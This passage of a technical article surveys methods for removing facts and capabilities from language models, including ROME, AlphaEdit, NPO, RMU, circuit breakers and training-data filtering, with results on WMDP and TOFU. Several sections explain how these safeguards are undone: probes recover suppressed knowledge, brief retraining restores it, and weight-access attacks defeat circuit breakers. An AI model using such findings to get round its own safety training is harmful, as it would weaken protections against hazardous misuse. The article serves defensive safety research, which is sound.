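They repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring a feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for an attention part. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when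 the model processes the last token of its name.

They treat the feed-forward part as a store of keys and values. Its first step turns the incoming activity into a list of numbers, the key k, which identifies the subject. Its second step multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce another list, the value v = Wk. This value carries information about the subject to later layers.

### ROME: rewriting one entry

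If this picture is right, an editor can change a fact by making the same key retrieve a different value. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), does this in one middle layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the key, k\*, by running the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the keys.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the search keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the tower does not turn into something else.
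3. It replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The first bracket is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now gives. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v\*. The matrix C summarizes the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change's effect on common keys.

The formula also shows why editing one subject can change others. Suppose, for simplicity, that C has no effect and that all keys have length 1. A subject keeps its old value if its key is at right angles to k\*, but it receives 60% of the change if its key has a dot product of 0.6 with k\*, even if nobody meant to edit that subject.

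Editors therefore use three scores. Meng and colleagues measured them on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, on the prompt used for the edit.
- The *paraphrase* score applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt.
- *Locality*, which Meng and colleagues call the neighborhood score and others call specificity, is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the old object, which is correct for them, still beats the new one.

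ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for paraphrase and 75.4% for locality on GPT-2 XL. Locality was 78.1% before any edit, so ROME lowered it only slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the false statement matched ROME's efficacy but cut locality to 40.4%. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Some other editing methods also changed the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, but ROME did not.

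These scores only check whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so an edit can count as a success even when the old answer is almost as probable. After ROME edits, the new answer's probability on the edit prompt was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's. On paraphrases the gap fell to 62.7 points, which leaves more room for the old answer to come out. A later section covers harder rewordings and other languages.

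ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so a team that changed the answer to "What is Q made from?" would need a second edit for "What do A and B make?". An edit must also replace the old object with a new one, so the team would have to choose a false recipe for the model to state, when it would prefer the model to have no recipe.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues meant it as a tool for studying models. Its successor, MEMIT, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give the update in a common notation. Let the columns of K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and desired values of the new facts, and let K₀ hold the keys of facts to preserve, usually estimated from 100,000 triples from Wikipedia. For a single batch of edits, the change to W is

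Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This is a least-squares compromise that minimizes the total error on the new and preserved facts together. When editors apply batch after batch, the errors on the preserved facts accumulate, and the model can eventually lose the ability to write coherent sentences.

AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a constraint. It computes a projection matrix P that strips from any update the part that would alter the output for the preserved keys. Because ΔPK₀ = 0,

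(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and the preserved facts keep their values however large the update is. In practice few directions are exactly free of preserved keys, so Fang and colleagues accept those where the overlap is very small.

The table shows scores on CounterFact after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
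| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit does much better than its predecessors, but locality still falls by more than 21 points. Its guarantee covers only the sampled facts, which may not include the neighbors of an edited fact.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed these three scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. A company that honored a hundred deletion requests a day would reach 5,000 edits in under two months. AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven across newer models. Editing on this scale lowered the models' general ability and damaged their refusal behavior, so removing enough facts this way may weaken the safeguards from refusal training.

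### Unlearning a fact without replacing it

Unlearning needs no false object. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Training adjusts the weights to make the right answer a to a question q more likely, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make it less likely, by minimizing

L = log P(a | q)

averaged over the forget set. The trouble is that this loss has no floor. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the algorithm keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the changes damage everything else the weights do.

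Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. It compares the current probability of the answer with its probability in a frozen copy of the original model. If r is the ratio of the two, the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a setting that researchers often leave at 1. This cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β at 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1. It drops to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The push therefore fades as the model forgets.

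Both methods usually include a second term that trains the model on the retain set, but they still need careful tuning. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tried many settings for gradient ascent and for SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model collapsed more often than it forgot the target information. Other methods, which scramble the model's internal activity on the forget set, belong with the case for removing concepts.

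### TOFU: invented authors and a real reference

TOFU is a benchmark for fact-level unlearning on which the retrained reference takes little compute to produce. It contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each, and *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) treats each pair as one fact. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then use an algorithm to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can have learned about them only from this fine-tuning, so researchers can produce the reference by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on the remaining authors.

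*Cascade* (2026) shows how far common unlearning algorithms can fall short of a reference model retrained without the forget set. The original model gave the right answers in the forget set a probability of 0.98, and the reference gave them 0.10. Eight existing methods reduced the probability only to between 0.58 and 0.89, with gradient ascent at 0.66 and NPO at 0.64. The reference can predict some answers it never saw in training, so an algorithm that pushed the probability to zero would not match it either.

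TOFU is simpler than real training data, which limits what results on it can show about real models. In the version that *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* uses, all the facts to remove concern two invented authors, so each passage of training text contains either only facts to remove or only facts to keep, whereas web pages mix the two. TOFU's facts also appear about equally often in the training data, while real facts range from a phone number on one web page to the capital of France, which appears on a great many.

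### Well-known facts are harder to remove

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether that range matters. They generated 10,000 fictitious biographies, with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained small GPT-2 models on them from scratch. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. Nothing else distinguished them, so any difference in forgetting had to come from repetition.

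The models also learned to answer questions about half of the people, and could then answer about 80% of questions about the others. Krishnan and colleagues unlearned such question-and-answer pairs, then tested the model by asking the questions and by having it complete a sentence from the biography. After gradient ascent in the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for common and rare people alike. On the sentences, the model kept about 20 points more accuracy for the common people than for the rare ones. Larger models had a wider gap between the two tests, because they lost the answers to the questions but retained more of the biographies.

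Training the model to reply "I don't know" had even less effect on what it had stored. The model stopped answering the questions, but its accuracy on the sentences never fell below 98%, so this was almost entirely suppression, as the first section defines it, rather than removal.

Krishnan and colleagues then studied OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, and counted how often each subject and answer occurred close together in that data. Among country capitals, the median pair occurred about 1.7 million times in the common group and about 4,900 times in the rare group. Rare facts were again easier to unlearn for a given loss of useful ability. In some cases the model stopped producing a common answer, but its score for recognizing that answer as true stayed at 99% or above.

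Popularity also affects how much removing a fact damages others. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) sorted 11,600 real facts by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all of them, then used gradient ascent to remove either the most popular tenth or the least popular tenth. The model scored 87% on the facts it was supposed to keep when they removed rare facts, but 41% when they removed popular ones. Removing popular facts also left it with a score of 32% on other facts about the same subjects. In one failure, the model answered "LaBaguette" when asked for the capital of France.

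### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

In the popularity experiments on Llama and most work on TOFU, researchers fine-tune the facts into the model shortly before removing them, but hazardous knowledge would more often come from pretraining. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases using a new benchmark, DUET, which contains 28,600 facts that Llama 3.1 8B already knew. The researchers unlearned some of these facts from the model as released and from a copy first fine-tuned on the whole benchmark. The table gives their results for NPO on facts about cities, scored from 0 to 1 by how much the model's words overlap with the right answer.

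| Model | Facts removed | Score on removed facts | Score on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Rare | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.87 → 0.79 |
| As released | Popular | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned first | Rare | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned first | Popular | 0.94 → 0.36 | 0.99 → 0.85 |

Fine-tuning the model before unlearning made forgetting smoother and preserved more of the other facts. In the fine-tuned copy, unlearning at this setting removed the popular facts, but it also removed more of the facts meant to be kept. At gentler settings, the popular facts were harder to remove.

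In the second row, unlearning appears to have improved the model's knowledge of the facts it was meant to lose. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the procedure gave the model further practice on familiar material. But on their second measure, in which another language model graded the same answers for accuracy, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The wording may have moved closer to the reference answers while the content got worse. The effect also depends on the model. In Gemma 7B as released, gradient ascent cut the score on popular facts from 0.70 to 0.03, but it also removed most of the facts the model was meant to keep.

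The comparison suggests that results on freshly taught facts are too optimistic for safety work. Borisiuk and colleagues recommend the extra fine-tuning as a preparatory step, but for Q this would mean teaching the model the recipe again before removing it. The outlook is better for privacy, because private details are usually rare, and current methods remove rare facts with the least damage.

### Choosing which weights to change

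Gradient methods can alter every weight in the model or only some of them, and the choice affects how thoroughly the model forgets. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages of recall. The first is fact lookup, in which feed-forward parts of the model add information about a subject to its internal activity. The second is extraction, in which later parts pick out the relevant piece and turn it into an answer. If training disables only extraction, the fact is still present in the activity, and the model may retrieve it by another route when asked a different kind of question.

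To test this, they trained Gemma-7B to forget which athletes play basketball. They changed different sets of weights and then asked about the athletes both with the prompt used in training and as a multiple-choice question with four sports. Lower is better in both columns.

| Weights changed | Accuracy on training prompt | Accuracy on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
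| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Fact-lookup layers, found by hand | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All feed-forward parts | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Causal tracing, the method behind ROME, and attribution patching, a faster related method, both rank parts of the model by their effect on its final answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this favors the extraction stage. A team that checked only the training prompt would have rated attribution patching a complete success.

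The 11% score is lower than the roughly 25% a model would get by guessing, which suggests that this one had partly learned to avoid the word "basketball". Guo and colleagues got better evidence of removal by briefly retraining each model on two of the forgotten athletes. The version with altered lookup layers resisted relearning the most, while the others recovered the facts about the remaining basketball players within a few steps.

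Finding those layers took manual analysis, and they varied. For athletes in Gemma-7B they were layers 2 to 7, and for a set of general facts in Gemma-2-9B they were three separate groups between layers 3 and 17. To use the method on Q, a team would first have to find the layers where its own model looks up chemistry.

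## The case for removing concepts inside the model

A team that removes the fact "Q is made from A and B" still has to deal with the reverse question and every related fact. The concept of Q is a wider target. If a model uses one internal representation of Q whenever Q comes up, disabling that representation should affect every question about Q, including wordings the team didn't anticipate.

Some evidence supports the premise. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models often represent a grammatical concept, such as tense, in the same way across very different languages. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the internal activity behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on which attack led to it. If so, developers would need good examples of harmful answers but wouldn't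 have to anticipate every prompt that might produce one.

To remove a concept inside a model, developers have to define it in terms of the model's activations. They can look for a direction that represents the concept, pick out a feature with a sparse autoencoder, or collect texts about the concept and scramble the model's activations on them.

### Erasing a direction

A direction is a line in the space of a model's internal activity along which some property varies. Researchers usually find one by comparing contrasting examples. For Q, they could average the model's activity over texts about Q and subtract its average over texts about other chemicals. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar contrast. The researchers told the model in one prompt that it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and in another that it was an expert, then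 took the difference in activity.

Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the model's activity at some token. The projection that erases v is

P = I − vvᵀ, so that Ph = h − (v · h)v.

The dot product v · h measures how far the activity h extends along v, and the formula subtracts that component. Afterwards v · Ph is zero, so later layers receive nothing along v.

Removing one concept can weaken others whose directions overlap with it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) calculated this effect for two features whose directions have dot product ρ. Erasing one with an orthogonal projection leaves the other with √(1 − ρ²) of its length, which is 80% when ρ is 0.6. A slanted projection can preserve the second feature completely, but it stretches some other activity by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and about 3.2 when ρ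 is 0.95. If the two features point in exactly opposite directions, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

Samanta and Singh's group also measured this in 30 small networks that each packed 16 features into 4 dimensions and had one such opposite pair. Erasing the target reduced its detection to chance but more than doubled the error on its neighbor, from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE, a more refined method that removes what linear predictors can use while changing the activity as little as possible, did about as much damage.

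### Switching off a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. In the form that *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes, it computes

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then h ≈ Σ a_f d_f.

Each direction d_f is called a feature, and the non-negative number a_f measures how active it is. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, so only hundreds of features, out of tens or hundreds of thousands, are active at once. Many features seem to match ideas that people recognize. Developers can suppress a concept by changing a_f while the model runs. They can't change all of h this way, because the sum never reproduces h perfectly and changing the features doesn't affect the part it misses.

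The autoencoder learns its dictionary without any information about Q, but someone still has to decide which features make up the concept, and the result depends on the texts they use to decide. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) measures how often each feature is active in a forget set of texts related to bioweapons and in a retain set of other biology texts. It discards any feature that is active on more than a chosen share of the retain set's tokens, such as 0.01%, and ranks the rest by how often they are active in the forget set.

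Early results were mixed. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that setting biology features to zero did little and that the researchers had to use negative values instead. Changing several features together caused side effects at least as large as those of RMU, a method explained below. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes such results to imprecise edits and adds a classifier that allows the edit only when the input seems to concern the forget set. This makes the method more precise, but suppressing the concept now depends partly on how the classifier labels the request. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) instead uses the features to guide a lasting change to the weights.

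### RMU: scrambling the activity on a corpus

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, doesn't look for the concept at all. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced it, and Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, set out its objective. It works as follows:

1. The developers choose a layer, a random direction u of length 1 and a large number c, and keep all three fixed.
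2. On each token t of the forget set, training pushes the new model's activity at that layer toward c·u. The forget loss is L_F = Σ ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖².
3. On each token of the retain set, training keeps the activity close to that of a frozen copy of the original model. The retain loss is L_R = Σ ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖².
4. The developers minimize L = L_F + αL_R, where α sets how much the retain set counts.

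Since u is random, it has nothing to do with biology or weapons. The concept removed is whatever the forget-set texts share that the retain set lacks. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the research papers behind their exam questions, and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Their early method, which pushed activity from expert toward novice, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would score 25%). The model kept most of its general knowledge but lost much of its introductory virology. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the retain set, which did not specify precisely what to keep.

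The boundary can also depend on individual words. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set could make these models misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. If all forty documents about Q mention a common solvent, a question about cleaning paintbrushes with that solvent might get a garbled answer.

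*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* explains the garbling. Pushing the activity toward a random direction makes the model less confident about the next token, so it writes something wrong or meaningless. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, describes RMU as flooding the model with junk whenever the subject seems hazardous. Using their access to the weights, the researchers removed most of the junk, and the model regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. The remaining loss suggests that RMU also has a deeper effect, but the note's attempt to identify it was inconclusive.

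### Circuit breaking: interrupting harmful answers

Zou and colleagues extended this approach from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers in general. Their method, circuit breaking, trains a copy of the model so that its activity on harmful text no longer resembles the original's:

1. The developers collect a set of harmful answers, x_s, and a retain set, x_r, of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the model already refuses harmful requests, they remove those requests from x_s and keep only the answers, because the requests would trigger a refusal. They also add examples of refusals to x_r.
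2. They run each text through the original model and the copy, and record the activity of both.
3. For harmful text, the loss is L_s = max(0, cos(old activity, new activity)). The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so training turns the new activity away from the old until they are at right angles, and then stops.
4. For the retain set, the loss L_r is the distance between the old activity and the new.
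5. At step t of T, they minimize c_s L_s + c_r L_r, where c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T. All the weight is on harmful text at the start, and the two losses count equally at the end.

Circuit breaking reduced the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model complied with from 38.1% to 3.8%, on average, across ten test conditions. Nine of the conditions were attacks that the training had not used. The model's conversational ability hardly changed, but it refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. On five of the conditions, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against circuit breaking and 9.0% against a linear probe that was trained on the same data and set to stop answers with about the same rate of false alarms.

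This is probably the best evidence that acting on representations protects against unforeseen wordings, but it gives less support to the idea that harm has a single representation. Zou and colleagues divided their examples into six categories, trained a model on each category alone, and tested it on all six. Each model was well protected against the category it was trained on, but its protection against the others depended on how closely they resembled its training examples. Training on examples of illegal activities in general protected against more kinds of harm than training on examples of cybercrime.

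### Knowledge and toxic language need different objectives

An objective that removes one kind of concept may not remove another, even if developers change the examples. Hazardous knowledge is something a model can recall, whereas toxic language is a propensity, a tendency to write in a certain way. When Atil and colleagues applied their objective for hazardous knowledge, a variant of RMU, to toxic text in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, toxicity fell by only 2–3%.

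They then trained linear probes to recognize toxic text at different layers. In Llama 3.1, the directions the probes found mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5 between layers, so erasing one of them would leave much of the others. Atil and colleagues therefore chose nine layers at different depths and minimized

L_F = Σ (M_i(x) · v_i)²,

where M_i(x) is the activity at layer i on the last token of a toxic text x, and v_i is that layer's own toxicity direction. The loss is zero when the activity is at right angles to v_i in every chosen layer. This objective cut toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model. Changing only one or two layers had almost no effect.

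The result on toxicity is clearer than the one on knowledge. Atil and colleagues rate each method from 0 to 1 by multiplying a score for forgetting by a score for general knowledge. Their own method for hazardous knowledge did best on three of the models but scored zero on Llama 3.1, which scored 0.29 unaltered. The drop suggests that the model lost its general knowledge along with the hazardous kind. The study covers only two targets, but it gives some reason to doubt that concepts are all one kind of thing that one method can remove. A team worried about Q would have to work out whether its concern is the model's knowledge of Q or its willingness to discuss it.

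### One French feature in Gemma 3

Languages are a clean test of what an intervention on a concept removes, because researchers can measure writing and understanding separately. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the effects of switching off features tied to one language, such as French. The models became much worse at predicting text in that language, while their performance in other languages changed far less. The researchers described this as losing a specific language capability.

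*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested that description by measuring whether Google's open model Gemma 3 could produce, understand and translate a language. Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from writing French but left its understanding of French and its general reasoning intact. The study concludes that such interventions change a model's output rather than its knowledge.

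Other experiments fit this reading. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature switched the language of a model's output with up to 90% success. A model could hardly learn Japanese from a change to one number, so the feature must select a language the model can already produce. *Translation Heads* (2026) studied attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, in a larger Gemma 3 model. When researchers disabled 1% of the heads, choosing those that handle the output language, the model's translations into French switched to English and other languages. When they disabled 1% that handle meaning, the model kept writing French but left out parts of the original.

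Knowledge of Q may not separate into writing and checking as easily as language does, since the choice of language is partly a matter of style. If it does separate, a model with its Q feature switched off would never write the recipe, but a user could still use it to check whether a recipe from elsewhere was right.

### What remains in the hidden states

Xu and colleagues write that unlearning for safety typically fails by leaving a "suppressed but recoverable skill". Li and colleagues had tested their altered models for this. They trained linear probes on the models' internal activity at every layer to choose among the four answers to each exam question. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the knowledge was not merely hidden.

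Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that this test is too easy, because an intervention can pass it by scrambling the model's ranking of four options. They used a generative probe, which has to write the answer out. For each layer of an altered model, they trained a copy of the model's output layer to produce the right answers from the activity of the layer being probed. They trained it on 80% of the forget set's questions and tested it on the other 20%.

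They did this on three benchmarks, testing three existing methods on TOFU's invented authors, five on the BBC news articles in MUSE-News, and four on WMDP's biology questions. For nearly all the methods, the probes recovered more from the hidden layers than appeared in the models' answers. On the news articles, the altered models reproduced almost none of the text, but probes at several layers recovered a good deal of it. In one example, a model altered with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a celebrity's party, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had scored better than NPO on the original multiple-choice biology test, but leaked more when the probes generated written answers.

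A theorem in the same paper explains how this can happen. Let R be the hidden state just before the output layer, S the sensitive content, Z the next token and C the preceding text. Suppose the content moves the hidden state along a direction v, to an average position μ_S, with random variation of variance τ². Let ε measure how much moving along v changes the relative scores of the possible next tokens. Under these assumptions,

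I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S), and I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

Here I is the information one quantity carries about another, and N measures how spread out the positions are. Training can shrink ε to zero by changing only the output layer. The answers then reveal nothing along v, but the information in the hidden state is unchanged. The theorem shows that a hidden state can hold information that the answers don't reveal, and the probes suggest that this happens in real models.

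Samanta and colleagues saw the same thing in small networks. They trained networks to stop reporting one feature, which lowered its detection score to 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number in the output layer raised the score to 0.815. But when they also let training change the earlier layer, restoring that number no longer improved detection, and a linear probe of the hidden state fell to near chance as well. More flexible probes still found traces of the feature. Training can therefore weaken a representation, but only if it changes the layers that form it, as Guo and colleagues also found for facts about athletes.

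Reisizadeh and colleagues propose to do this deliberately. Their method, PARS, trains probes to extract the forget set from several layers, then changes the model so that even the best probes do badly. To test it, they briefly retrained each altered model on a small part of the forget set and measured how much of the news text the model recovered. The original model scored 56.3 on this measure.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after brief retraining |
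|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM (NPO adapted to resist retraining) | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS resisted retraining best. By these figures, its score afterward was 35% lower than SAM's, though the paper's text gives 61%. But SimNPO ended well above the original model, so it must have learned some of the text anew during retraining. The tables don't show how much a model that had never seen the articles would learn from the same retraining, so it's unclear how much of the recovery is new learning. The same caution applies to the probes, which also train on part of the forget set.

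### When users cannot touch the weights

Attacks that need access to a model's internals may matter little to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Li and colleagues designed their method for that case, in which an attacker sees the model's words and perhaps their probabilities, but can't attach a probe to layer 28. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning again before anyone uses the fine-tuned version. Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack on a 34-billion-parameter model, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, while the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

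Two questions are a small test, and suppression has to hold every time a user asks. Reisizadeh and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 64 replies contained a correct answer, a test that requires no access to the weights. On TOFU, the original model scored 84.3 out of 100, the model altered with RMU scored 96.7, and even the one altered with PARS scored 73.7. Lucky guesses account for some of this, but these scores are too high for a company to judge suppression by a single reply.

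The argument doesn't help developers who publish their weights. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that attacks on the numbers a model receives as input succeeded every time against models with circuit breakers. These attacks generally require access to the weights.

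## The case for never teaching a capability: filtering the training data

People who download a model can probe its hidden states and undo many of the changes described so far, but they can't recover the recipe for Q from a model that never learned it. Rewording the request or translating it into another language doesn't help, and even a successful jailbreak produces only a guess.

Filtering the training data also makes removal easier to define. Unlearning algorithms are meant to approximate a model retrained without the chosen documents. Filtering produces that model directly, so developers don't have to judge how close an approximation came or find the layers where the model retrieves chemistry knowledge.

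Filtering can also target a whole capability. If developers leave out everything written about making substances like Q, the model misses the recipe, the answer to the reverse question and much of the background needed to work out a new recipe. But a filter sorts documents, so someone has to translate the capability into a rule for which documents to remove.

### From a capability to a list of words

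For biological weapons, researchers usually start from WMDP, the exam that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants describe, stage by stage, how someone might misuse biology, chemistry or computing, and then write multiple-choice questions about what that person would need to know. To avoid publishing truly dangerous questions, the experts asked about research that precedes a hazard, topics that border on it, or components of it. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The later conference version has 3,668.

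Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to check whether the public WMDP questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

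O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, turned the biology part of this exam into a filter:

1. They took the 24,453 documents in Li and colleagues' biology forget set.
2. They had a language model list the key terms in these documents, which gave them a blocklist.
3. They searched every document in the training data for terms on the list. Documents with fewer than two passed without further checks.
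4. They ran a classifier on the rest to estimate whether each document contained the kind of knowledge that WMDP tests. They had trained it on 198,184 documents, some labeled by experts and some by a language model.

The filter thus targets a capability, the broadest unit, using strings, the narrowest. Exam questions stood in for the capability, the questions were used to find research papers, and the papers supplied a list of strings. A classifier trained on labels then determined which matches to keep. Each step can miss something. For Q, the list might include the names of A and B, but a document that uses an older name for each, or that is in Danish, could pass the initial string check and stay in the training data.

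The filtering rule is simpler for biological sequences, which are already sorted by type of organism, than for web pages, which carry no such label. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from models trained on these sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

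### Deep Ignorance: a filter tested at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered data. Another trained on data from a "strong" filter, which used only the blocklist and dropped every document it flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a final phase that contained more instructional and specialist text. A "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the final one. The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase, so the share removed fell to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

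Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second is a fill-in test of 1,076 questions. Without showing the model the options together, the evaluators measure the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice.

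The filtered models scored no better than chance on the fill-in test. They did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice, as intended, but better than models with circuit breaking. They may have used hints left in the answer options. Their scores outside biology did not fall overall.

Filtering did best when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models' weights by retraining them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text from the WMDP forget set. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with defenses added after training. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models what had been removed from their training data.

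O'Brien and colleagues doubt that having to train for 10,000 steps would stop a determined attacker, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get, and cite what WMDP cost to make. They also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

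### When the prompt supplies the information

Filtering the training data does not protect against a user who already has the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model both answered well. A model that had never read about Q could likewise explain a recipe that a user pasted in.

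Circuit breaking held up better here because it disrupts the model's activity when the subject comes up, whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. Models with both defenses did best overall. But no model withstood retraining combined with a helpful passage in the prompt, even with both defenses.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the user can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. A company that runs its own model could use the weakness on purpose, by connecting a filtered model to a library of restricted documents only for trusted users.

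### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out a whole document because of two unwanted sentences also discards the useful text around them, but keeping the document leaves those sentences in the training data. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered single tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighboring subject to preserve, because the models they could afford to train were too small to show truly dangerous abilities. Their method has four steps:

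1. They took a sparse autoencoder for another company's model and had a language model pick out the features that concern medicine, about 600 of them.
2. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with any such activity, so that it covered the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
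3. Running this procedure on all the training data would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels.
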